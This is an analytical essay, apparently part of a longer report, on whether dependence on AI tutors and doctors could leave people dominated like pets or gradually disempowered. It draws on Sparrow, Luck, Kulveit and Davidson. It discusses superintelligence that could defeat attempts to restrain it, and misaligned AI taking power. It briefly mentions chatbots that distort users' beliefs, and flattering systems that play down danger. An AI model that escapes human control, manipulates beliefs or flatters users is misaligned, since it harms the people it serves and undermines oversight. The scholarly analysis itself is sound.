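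Minsky may not have said the line about pets. Muehlhauser's (2016) study of early AI forecasts gives several reasons to distrust the article that quotes him. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations in it, and later said that its best-known forecast, of a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, was "made up". Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, complained that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald".

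However, none of the denials that Muehlhauser cites mentions pets, and he didn't have a copy of the rebuttal. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* attributes a different version to Minsky, in which computers "won't even keep us as pets" within ten years. Minsky may have made the joke more than once, or someone may have misremembered it. The line is best treated as a remark that *Life* reported and Minsky may have disowned.

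A popular quotation from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, is misleading in another way, because it joins two separate answers from an interview. In TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, he imagines people being to robots what dogs are to humans, and says in the same sentence that he is rooting for the machines. In the original interview, by Liversidge (1987) for *Omni* magazine, Shannon said he was rooting for machines when asked whether strong chess computers depressed him. He made the remark about dogs later, when asked whether he could imagine being friends with a robot.

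In the same interview, Shannon said he didn't know whether machines would replace people. According to Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory*, he doubted that they "would take over". The combined quotation makes him sound as if he hoped they would.

The comparison became popular again in 2015, when Elon Musk told the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that people would be like a pet Labrador if they were lucky. A year later he said he didn't love the idea of being a house cat, and suggested connecting human brains to computers so that people could keep up with AI. Musk later founded xAI, which provides El Salvador's AI tutors.

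In March 2015 Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak wondered whether AI would leave people as gods, family pets or ants that get stepped on. By June he had come to favour being a pet. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes him as saying, "We want to be the family pet and be taken care of". Wozniak said he had started feeding his dog steak, on the principle of treating others as he would like to be treated. These remarks are mostly jokes and are not evidence about what will happen.

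### What being a pet involves

A pet's life has several features that can occur separately. Prisoners, for example, can't leave, but they aren't bred for their looks as many pets are. How well the comparison applies to people who rely on AI tutors or doctors therefore depends on how closely their situation matches a pet's on each feature.

| Feature | A pet's position | Someone who uses an AI tutor or AI doctor today |
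|---|---|---|
| Care | The owner provides food, shelter and treatment | Gets lessons or medical advice, and little else |
| Confinement | The owner decides when it goes out | A patient goes where they like; a pupil must attend school |
| No say | The owner chooses its diet, its vet and whether to neuter it | An adult patient can refuse treatment; a pupil has little say |
| No exit | It can't choose another owner | A patient can usually see a doctor; a pupil can rarely change schools |
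| Breeding | People choose its mate and its traits | Nothing similar |

Pupils resemble pets more than patients do, because children have long had to attend schools they didn't choose and learn what adults decided. This is an objection to schooling itself, and adding an AI tutor doesn't obviously make it worse. A tutor that lets a child work at her own pace might even give her more say over her day.

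The biggest worry for patients is being unable to switch to another doctor. In a village whose only clinician is an AI, patients have nowhere else to go, and more places could end up like this if AI doctors drove human ones out of business. Unlike a dog at the vet, though, these patients could still refuse the AI's advice.

The comparison with pets is weakest when it comes to breeding. Fertility clinics use AI to help rank embryos, but they do so for people who want a child. A somewhat closer parallel is how products shape their users. People gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or values, so a company that trained its chatbot only on ratings could encourage that behaviour. Over many years, this might change what people want from a teacher or doctor, much as breeders made dogs friendlier. But people can notice this and argue about it,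 and they can have children without the company's permission.

### Whether pets of kind owners are wronged

Philosophers who write about animals disagree about whether there is anything wrong with being a well-treated pet. The American legal scholar Gary Francione thinks there is. In a 2016 essay, he and Anna Charlton argued that the law treats pets as property, so an owner's interests nearly always come before the pet's. They also objected that pets depend on people throughout their lives, even for when they eat and go outside. Francione and Charlton live with rescued dogs and love them, but they want people to stop breeding pets and would not let dogs breed even if only two were left in the world.

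The objection that pets are property doesn't apply to patients or pupils, because nobody owns them. The objection to lifelong dependence might apply, but it would also imply that many disabled people lead degrading lives, because they need help every day with eating and going out. That would be an insulting thing to say about them.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that everyone depends on others at some stage of life, and that dependence becomes degrading only when the stronger party ignores what the weaker one wants. They propose making domesticated animals, including pets, citizens with a right to live in the community and to have their interests count in its decisions. People who know an animal well would interpret its wishes, much as carers help people with severe cognitive disabilities to express theirs.

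If Donaldson and Kymlicka are right, people could depend on AI doctors for all their medical care and still be equals in the ways that matter, provided they kept their votes and rights. Unlike animals, people wouldn't need interpreters to say what they want. But the animals in Donaldson and Kymlicka's proposal would still rely on humans to enforce their citizenship. If one person mistreated a dog, other people could stop them. People under a superintelligent AI would need someone strong enough to restrain it on their behalf, and it isn't clear who that would be.

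### Sparrow's argument that a kind master is still a master

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, applies Pettit's account to superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. Many researchers who worry about such a system want to make it friendly, so that it goes on caring about human welfare. Sparrow has no firm view on whether superintelligence is coming, but argues that a friendly one would still be a disaster. Adapted slightly from Luck's reconstruction, the argument runs:

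1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nothing dominates them.
3. Anything that can interfere arbitrarily in people's choices dominates them, even if it never interferes.
4. A friendly superintelligent AI could interfere arbitrarily in people's choices.
5. Therefore, people should not want a friendly superintelligent AI to exist.

Many people who value freedom would reject Pettit's account of what it is. If freedom is only the absence of interference, a friendly AI that leaves people alone doesn't make them less free. Sparrow suspects that this view is popular in AI circles partly because people with technology fortunes, who have a lot of unchecked power themselves, fund much of the research on friendly AI. That may help explain the view's popularity, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong.

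Sparrow uses pets to illustrate the claim that having power over someone is enough to dominate them, even if the power goes unused. He writes that the pets of kind owners are still pets, just as a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. A dog may roam the house freely, but only for as long as its owner allows it.

The claim that a friendly AI could interfere arbitrarily needs the most defence, because a friendly AI might ask people what they wanted and then do it. Sparrow replies that asking isn't enough. A government must listen to its citizens, but the citizens must also be able to overthrow it if it fails to persuade them. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to restrain it. If they are right, a friendly superintelligence would listen to people only as long as it wanted to.

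Sparrow also uses what Pettit calls the eyeball test. Free citizens can look each other in the eye without fear or flattery, even if one is much richer. Sparrow expects people would instead try to please a superintelligent AI, as dogs try to please their owners, and would struggle to plan while worrying about how it might react.

This test is less reliable than the rest of the argument because it measures how people feel. Some users in Anthropic's study called Claude "Master" although it had no power to stop them from doing anything. Conversely, people can feel entirely at ease with a friendly chatbot whose owner has a great deal of power over them.

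Sparrow concludes that people who take superintelligence seriously should reconsider whether to do AI research at all. He accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, but thinks they should regard that prospect as a threat.

The argument doesn't apply directly to current AI tutors and AI doctors, because a hospital or an education ministry can cancel its contract. But only the fourth step depends on superintelligence, so anyone who accepts the first three should also object to a company that a country could neither replace nor regulate, no matter how good the company's medical advice was.

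### An AI that cannot act against people

The argument would seem not to apply to an AI built so that it could never act against people's interests, since it would have no power to interfere arbitrarily. Sparrow partly agrees. He argues that an AI that cannot harm people would leave them free, but one that merely never wants to would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to.

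He doubts that anyone could build the second kind. The limits would have to make certain desires impossible, and he is unsure whether something with such limits would count as a genuine agent. Permanently fixing an AI's aims would also be risky, because its idea of what is good for people might be wrong.

Luck has a good answer to the worry about agency. Most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them from being agents. The practical doubt is harder to answer, at least for a superintelligent AI. It is often easy to limit a narrow system without changing its desires. For example, the AI that prescribes acne treatments in Utah can choose only from a short list, so it couldn't prescribe an opioid whatever its aims.

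Someone still has to write the list, and if the company could add opioids to it overnight without asking anyone, the list would protect patients from the AI but not from the company. Limits protect people's freedom only if the people affected have some control over who can change them.

### Luck's comparison with God

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the AI with God. Many philosophers conceive of God as at least as powerful and as good as any friendly AI. Such a God could interfere in people's lives without their permission, and they couldn't overthrow him or face him as equals. If Sparrow's argument works, people should also want God not to exist.

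Many people will find that hard to accept, including some who don't believe in God but wish they could. Luck thinks they should reject the argument's first premise, that people should want to be free, at least if that means completely free. He asks readers to imagine two futures in which humanity becomes decadent and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. In one, a friendly AI cannot act against human interests, and people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests when that is right, and it stops the attack.

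Luck thinks that the second future is clearly better, even though the AI in it dominates people. He concludes that people should want *optimal* freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have while someone can still interfere for the right reasons. He draws on the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some dominating power over their children because removing it completely would sacrifice things that children need more, such as adequate care and intimacy. She thinks parents should still choose the least dominating way of raising them.

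The comparison with God won't persuade everyone. The writer Christopher Hitchens thought that living under an all-powerful God would be like living in North Korea, and was glad to believe that none existed. The aliens example also concerns stopping people from harming others, which republicans have always allowed the law to do. Republicans would object that in Luck's future nobody can check whether the AI's reasons are good. Unlike parents' power, which ends when the child grows up, a superintelligent AI's power over people might never end. Luck acknowledges that adults differ from children in ways that matter here.

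He shows that domination is not always the worst option, though he doesn't claim that a friendly superintelligent AI would be good and isn't confident that it would be the right sort of being to have such power. A patient with a treatable cancer, for instance, might reasonably accept some domination in return for a cure, and Sparrow's argument gives no way to decide how much.

### The Culture

Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels about the Culture, which began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987, give a detailed picture of people living well under far more intelligent machines. AI systems called Minds run the Culture's spaceships and enormous artificial worlds. People live for centuries, don't need to work and can do almost anything they like. The main character of the first novel fights against the Culture because he thinks it has surrendered to its machines, but most of its citizens are happy.

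Someone who cares mainly about how well people's lives go could reasonably prefer this to any existing society. Unlike pets, the Culture's citizens vote on major decisions and can leave, and a large group does leave when the rest go to war. The citizens score high on care and low on everything else in the table of features above.

A republican would reply that the Culture's citizens keep their votes and their freedom to leave only because the Minds allow it. Banks's novels suggest a partial answer, because the Minds restrain each other. In *Excession* (1996), one Mind reads people's thoughts without permission, and the others shun it. If several superintelligent systems each had reason to stop the others from mistreating people, no single system could interfere as it liked. But people would have no control over that arrangement, and nothing would prevent the systems from agreeing to change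 it. The novels are also no evidence that such machines would be kind, since Banks chose to write the Minds that way.

### What it would mean to contest a far abler agent

Pettit's remedy for domination is to let people contest decisions, which requires them to understand the decisions well enough to object. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Politicians know less about interest rates than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bankers and replace them.

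Rost tests the assumption on an imaginary superintelligent AI with a limited role in government. The law confines it to certain tasks, people can override it, its mandate needs regular renewal, and it is at least trying to do its job. Rost judges it by six standards, from legitimacy to how well the system copes with failure, and finds deep problems with four. Better design might solve two of these, for example through tighter limits on the AI's role and the use of several AI systems instead of one. The other two are that people couldn't follow the AI's reasons and that it would dominate them. Rost thinks solving those two would take new political theory.

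Republican theorists normally respond to domination by reforming an institution, for instance by narrowing its powers or replacing its officials. If the domination comes from a gap in ability, there may be nothing to reform. The usual safeguards would also tend to fail together. A secretive central bank can still have to answer to politicians who can dismiss its head, but people couldn't independently assess a far more capable AI, so they would struggle to understand its reasons, judge its answers and enforce a punishment.

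An AI's reasoning may be hidden from people because a company keeps it secret or engineers lack the tools to read it. In 2016 Wisconsin's supreme court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, although its maker kept the method secret. People could have understood the program if they had been able to see how it worked. A superintelligent AI could present a new problem, because its reasoning might be too complex for any human to follow even if the company disclosed it fully.

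Rost considers the objection that this result is guaranteed, because anything beyond human understanding is bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same standards, so not everything fails them. This only partly answers the objection, because humans run all of those institutions, and the mixed results don't show that a far abler agent could ever pass.

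Medicine may be an easier case than government, because most patients already can't follow a specialist's reasoning but can still compare hospitals by survival rates or ask another specialist. Rost sees some promise in both approaches for AI, and suggests limiting it to areas where people can judge the outcomes and having several systems check each other. But an AI that understood the measures of success better than its overseers did could influence them, and a second opinion adds little if both systems run on the same model.

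Patients can also reject medical advice without having any expertise. Someone who knows nothing about cancer can refuse chemotherapy, and the doctors have to accept that. The same right would protect a patient from an AI doctor, however intelligent, as long as somebody enforced it. A pupil who is failed by an AI examiner is in a weaker position, because rejecting the grade doesn't get her a diploma. She needs someone with the power to change it, and that person would have to choose between her word and the judgement of an examiner with far more expertise than either of them.

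## The argument that dependence leads to subordination

A pupil who can't get an AI examiner's decision changed is subordinate to whoever runs the examiner, even if nobody set out to gain power over her. Several writers argue that whole societies could end up in a similar position through a series of sensible decisions to hand work over to AI.

### Enfeeblement

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, warns of a danger he calls enfeeblement. He points out that civilisation has lasted only because each generation taught it to the next, which he estimates has taken about a trillion person-years of teaching and learning. If machines can run hospitals and power stations by themselves, people will no longer have to learn how, and many may not bother. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, quotes Russell's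 description of people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines".

Enfeeblement could happen even if AI isn't hostile and does exactly what people ask, because people often ask for whatever saves effort today. Russell therefore thinks that engineers can't solve the problem alone, and that people would need a culture that values autonomy and ability.

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger discuss the further danger that people whose judgement had weakened might mismanage the hazardous technologies they inherited. Dan Hendrycks and two colleagues emphasise competition in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). In their account, companies gain an advantage by replacing employees with AI, and people hand over more tasks for convenience as life gets faster and more complicated. Eventually people have little reason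 to learn anything and depend on AI completely, like the passengers in the film *WALL-E*. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks adds that people could lose effective control if AI systems made the world more complex while people became less capable.

Enfeeblement alone doesn't amount to subordination, however. Passengers who can't steer may still own the ship and tell the crew where to go.

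### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud, David Krueger and three colleagues tried to explain how people could lose control of society to AI. They argue that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's help. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people healthy, educated and reasonably content. If AI did the work instead, that reason would weaken, and people would have to rely more on elections and consumer choice to protect them.

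Britain had this kind of need during the Boer War of 1899 to 1902, when the army alarmed the government by rejecting many volunteers as physically unfit. In 1906 Parliament allowed councils to provide school meals, and a year later it required medical inspections in schools. Reformers had campaigned for hungry children before the war, but the shortage of fit soldiers strengthened their case.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture, without assuming that any AI system seeks power. Beliefs that left people unable to work or raise children have tended to die out, but they might survive if AI produced most of the culture and did most of the work. Losses in one area could also speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer needed workers could pay for campaigns against taxing AI.

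### The argument for schools and clinics

Applied to AI tutors and AI doctors, the argument has five premises:

1. AI takes over most teaching and care.
2. Human expertise in teaching and medicine shrinks.
3. Schools, hospitals and governments stop needing human teachers and doctors, and so lose a reason to heed them.
4. Going back to human teaching and care becomes too costly.
5. The people who control the systems, or the systems themselves, then make the important decisions, and pupils and patients can't effectively contest them.

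The argument needs all five premises to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is about 33%. That is still high for such a bad outcome. The 33% also covers only this route to subordination. A government could, for example, use AI tutors to control what children learn without any teacher losing a skill.

### How quickly AI could take over

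AI tutors and AI doctors are cheap and always available, and AI diagnoses some difficult cases more accurately than physicians do. A hospital that pays more for less accurate diagnoses will come under pressure to use AI instead.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for expecting slow change. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they object to treating it as a separate species with a future of its own. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant.

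Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products with them and adopting those products. Different things limit the speed of each, so a better model doesn't immediately change how a hospital works. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and jobs around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's largest effects to take decades too, and more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. They present this as the median outcome rather than a certainty, and warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would do harm if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

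Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on how powerful AI is becoming. They call it transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but still think that people and organisations will set the pace of social change. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They ask how to make trials faster without losing their purpose, rather than treating the delay as a reason to relax. They disagree with those who think superintelligence will remove such delays, and with those who want to protect existing professions from disruption. They also report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, which suggests that AI is weaker at open-ended work than at tasks with easily verified answers.

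The adoption figures partly support them. Use of AI has spread quickly, with more than half of American doctors taking up OpenEvidence within two and a half years. But responsibility has shifted to AI much more slowly. Those doctors are still doing their old jobs, and the AI that issues new prescriptions in Utah can offer only acne treatments.

However, slow adoption doesn't refute an argument about *gradual* disempowerment. If AI took 40 years to replace most doctors, nearly all of today's doctors would have retired by then. The future that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also depends on people who can control AI well. Bainbridge found that in automated plants this job gets harder as the machine improves, and a doctor who overrides a very accurate system may do more harm than good.

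### Whether human expertise would shrink

The studies of working doctors only weakly support the idea that expertise would shrink, and those of students support it somewhat more. Expertise can also shrink without anyone losing skills. If hospitals hire fewer junior doctors because AI does the junior work, there will eventually be fewer senior doctors.

AI could instead raise human ability by teaching people or freeing their time. This has happened in the board game Go, where AI overtook the best players in 2016. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, and found that their decisions improved markedly after AI became superhuman. The players also made more new moves, so they were not just memorising the AI's. Doctors with more free time and an excellent AI teacher might improve in the same way.

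But professional Go players have to play without AI, and spectators want to watch people. Patients mostly want to get better and don't care whether the doctor worked unaided. Go suggests that people can stay skilled alongside a far better machine when someone rewards them for unaided skill. Hospitals and schools would have to create that reward deliberately.

### Whether institutions heed people because they need them

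Teachers and doctors have influence partly because they can strike or resign, and they sometimes use their position on behalf of the people they serve. In 2015 Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician in Flint, Michigan, used hospital records to show that more children had high levels of lead in their blood after the city changed its water supply. State officials disputed her findings before accepting them. An AI system could have spotted the same pattern, perhaps sooner, but whoever ran it would have decided whether to tell the public.

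Pupils and patients have influence as voters, parents, customers and people with legal rights, rather than because schools and hospitals need their labour. They could keep that influence even if AI replaced teachers and doctors. A group can do well without being needed at work. In many rich democracies, for example, governments protect pensions because retired people vote.

A common reply draws a comparison with states that live off oil. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, argues that governments funded by oil have less reason to look after citizens whose work they don't need, and that AI could have the same effect if most tax revenue came from AI companies. But the paper overstates the harm when it says that most people in such states, including Saudi Arabia and Oman, live in abject poverty. Both countries give their citizens free schooling and public healthcare, but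 little say over who rules them. These examples suggest that people whom a state doesn't need may end up much like pets, well cared for but with little say.

Norway also earns a lot from oil, but its citizens have kept their welfare state and their power to change the government. It was already a democracy with a working tax system when it found oil in 1969. So institutions can outlast a need that once supported them, at least if they were already strong.

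Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, makes a related objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as very rough notes. He argues that even if AI ended human wages, the income from AI would go to the people who own it, governments could tax it, and people with money would still decide what the economy produced. He accepts that this could leave most people with very little power, but says it wouldn't disempower everyone.

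Kulveit replied that property and taxes depend on the state, so people without wages would rely on it more. A pensioner who loses his pension may have nothing, unlike a worker who loses her savings but can earn more. Kulveit has also complained that critics keep moving the problem elsewhere. They expect the state to make up for lost economic power, and when he points out that the state may stop needing people, they expect culture to restrain it. If all three weaken together, people can't rely on any of them to make up for the others.

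This reply shows that the protections could fail together, but not that they will. The premise is plausible if it means only that institutions would lose one of their reasons to heed people, which is a much weaker claim than that they would lose every reason.

### Whether people could go back

Returning to human care would take longest where few human doctors were left to train others. Suppose a country needs 10,000 doctors, training takes ten years, and each doctor can train two others at a time. If the country has 2,000 doctors when it decides to return, it will have 6,000 after ten years and can reach its target after twenty. If it has only 100, it will need about fifty years. Retirements would lengthen both periods, while foreign doctors or AI tutors could shorten them.

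People might also not want to stop relying on AI. Hendrycks expects those who rely on it for emotional support to resist switching it off, even if it becomes dangerous in other ways. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar trap for governments, in which institutions delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow by comparison. People then get worse at making those decisions and end up unable to challenge the result.

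Competition between suppliers might keep dependence from leading to subordination. A hospital that is unhappy with one AI doctor can buy another, which limits how badly any supplier can treat it. But patients don't make that choice, and replacing one AI with another doesn't bring back human doctors.

Davidson's better objection is that slow problems leave time to respond. People will understand the problem better once it starts, and they can use AI to help solve it. This seems right about the number of doctors, because governments count them every year and would notice a collapse in training long before the last doctors retired. It is less reassuring about skill, since a country could have 10,000 licensed doctors who could no longer work without AI.

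Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change makes the next one worse, but the feedback could also run the other way. Lost jobs could lead to protests, for instance, and protests to new laws. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland's idea that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. English pupils resisted in a similar way in 2020, when their protests ended the use of the grading formula.

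Those pupils could see at once that the formula had lowered their grades, and teachers' assessments were available to replace it. Resistance would be harder to organise against an AI doctor that was usually better than a human doctor. Jedlička argues that conflict makes the future less predictable and that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major social disruption, but he does not claim that resistance would succeed.

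A return can be very difficult and still possible. Sienicki and Sienicki use the term "permanent disempowerment" only for cases in which people have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. They add that people could remain numerous and prosperous throughout. By that definition, a country that needed twenty years to recover would be in serious trouble but not permanently disempowered.

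### Who would decide

For now, the law generally leaves authority with people. Licensed professionals prescribe most medicines. Where an AI system may prescribe alone, as in Utah, elected governments can withdraw permission. State schools can likewise use AI tutors only because governments allow it.

The reply is that people can keep legal authority after losing real power. Duvenaud gave the example of the English monarchy in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Kings once held enormous power and ended up as figureheads, while the landed aristocracy missed out on most of the wealth created by the Industrial Revolution. A medical director who approves whatever the AI recommends could become a figurehead too.

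But English kings resisted losing their power. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled the country in 1688. The example shows that people can keep a title after losing the power that went with it, but it's weak evidence that they lose that power without resisting.

Davidson thinks that if people lose power to AI, the cause will usually be misalignment, meaning that the AI pursues aims its makers or users didn't intend. Without misalignment, the leaders of powerful states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and coordinate to stop it. He guesses that *everyone* losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power among a few people or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

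Kulveit answers that an AI can do what its developer wants and still not serve the people it affects. He expects institutions to build AI that serves their own interests rather than those of the officials nominally in charge. An AI doctor might be perfectly aligned with its hospital's aim of cutting costs and still recommend too few scans. Sharma and colleagues describe a less obvious version of the problem, in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but their work expresses values that aren't quite the people's own. Important work could then drift away from human values while people still appear to be doing it.

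Another co-author argued that leaders may also knowingly make bad bargains. Someone might accept a century of wealth and power in return for letting an AI take over afterwards, and rivals might have to match the deal to keep up. Davidson replied that a person with an aligned AI could hand the work over to it without giving up their long-term goals.

Davidson also questions whether giving AI more authority is bad. An aligned AI might be less selfish and more competent than people, and he compares letting people make the big decisions to letting a ten-year-old make them. This is a fair challenge to anyone who cares only about good results, but it won't satisfy someone who, like Sparrow, thinks people should be able to overrule even a benevolent master.

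A patient who can't appeal against a refusal of treatment is subordinate whether an AI or a small elite is in charge. The distinction matters a great deal for the remedy, though, because competition law and elections can restrain a company's owners but might not restrain a misaligned AI.

### What children come to value

Several of these objections assume that people will want to keep their power. AI tutors could undermine that assumption because they would teach the next generation of voters and parents. Kulveit makes a similar point against Davidson's claim that people with money will shape culture by choosing what to consume. People's choices depend on what they want, and culture largely forms those wants.

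Schooling can change political views. From 2004, China introduced new politics textbooks for upper secondary schools, province by province. Davide Cantoni and colleagues (2017) surveyed students at Peking University and found that those who had used the new textbooks thought better of the Chinese government and were more sceptical of free markets, as officials had intended. Unlike a textbook, an AI tutor can adjust its arguments to each child and respond to objections.

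There is also evidence that chatbots can change beliefs. In an experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024), a short conversation with GPT-4 reduced American adults' belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The chatbot was arguing for the truth, but a company or government could give it other aims. No comparable study has tracked how years with an AI tutor affect children's values.

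A single company can also change a chatbot's answers for all its users at once. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and reversed it. Grok is a public chatbot and the error was obvious, but a slight bias in an AI history tutor could go unnoticed for years.

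Rousse worries more about whether children learn to care about anything than about which values they learn. He treats caring as a set of skills that need practice, such as putting a vague concern into words and committing to something without knowing how it will turn out. A pupil who feels that a school rule is unfair might have to write several bad drafts before she understands why. If a chatbot writes her complaint, she may get the rule changed without learning what she thinks. Rousse offers no experiment showing this, but the effect he describes resembles the loss of learning among students who had AI do their work.

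He wants designers to move from catering to people's immediate wishes to helping them develop their own aims. Estonia's school app does something similar when it asks a pupil what an essay is for instead of writing it. But a tutor that overrides a child's wishes for her own good has more power over her values than one that follows them, and someone has to decide what is good for her. Commercial pressure may instead favor catering to immediate wishes. To make the strongest case he can that everyone could lose power, including elites, Davidson imagines companies selling increasingly flattering AI and most people preferring systems that play down the danger. He still finds it more plausible that a few people would stay in control.

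Parents, friends and human teachers also shape what children value. Jedlička mentions reactance, the tendency to push back when people feel that someone is threatening their freedom, which is common among teenagers. But the Estonian pupils who stressed that AI can't replace teachers had grown up with human teachers, and a generation without them might not recognise what AI tutors lacked.

### Safeguards

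Since the argument needs all five premises, a safeguard only has to break one of them. Most of the obvious candidates have a serious weakness:

| Safeguard | Premise it would break | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A right to a human teacher or doctor | AI takes over most teaching and care | Means little without enough staff |
| Paid posts and regular unaided practice for human staff | Expertise shrinks; going back is too costly | Expensive, and may mean worse care during practice |
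| Votes for patients, parents and staff on governing boards | Institutions lose a reason to heed people | Members may defer to the AI |
| Several independent suppliers and records that can move between them | Going back is too costly, in part; one supplier decides | Suppliers may use the same model |
| Public ownership of the systems | A private company decides | Gives more power to the government |
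| Appeals to a person who can change the result | People can't contest decisions | The person needs enough expertise to judge |

Retaining human capacity is the most important safeguard, because several of the others depend on it. A right to a human doctor is worthless if the waiting list is ten years long, and nobody can appeal to an expert if no experts remain. In the example of the country that needs 10,000 doctors, keeping 2,000 instead of 100 shortens the recovery by about thirty years. Those doctors would need to treat some patients without AI, so a government would have to pay for work that an AI system might do better.

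A right to a human teacher or doctor would most help people who already have one. In a village with no clinic, banning AI care until a doctor arrived would leave patients without care. A government could allow AI care there and set a date for sending a human clinician, so that the stopgap didn't become permanent by default.

Critch and Krueger propose monitoring abilities such as literacy, numeracy and attention span across the population, so that people would notice a decline. Schools already test some of these, but they would need to test pupils without AI and keep the tests comparable over decades. Monitoring would warn of shrinking expertise but not prevent it. Kapoor and colleagues emphasize resilience, which would also help, since a society that can cope when AI fails has less reason to fear depending on it.

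*Position* argues for taxing AI before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens. Such a tax could pay for human teachers and doctors. But a government that got most of its revenue from AI would resemble an oil state, and might be more reluctant to restrict the companies that funded it. The tax would therefore work better alongside strong elections and courts than in place of them.

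Public ownership has a similar problem. It would stop a company from changing a tutor's lessons to suit its owner, but a government could then change them to suit itself, as China did with its textbooks. A school system could require whoever runs an AI tutor to publish the tutor's instructions, announce changes in advance and let outside researchers test how it handles politics and religion. Parents and teachers would also need the power to reject changes, because disclosure alone does little to help a child who still has to use a biased tutor.
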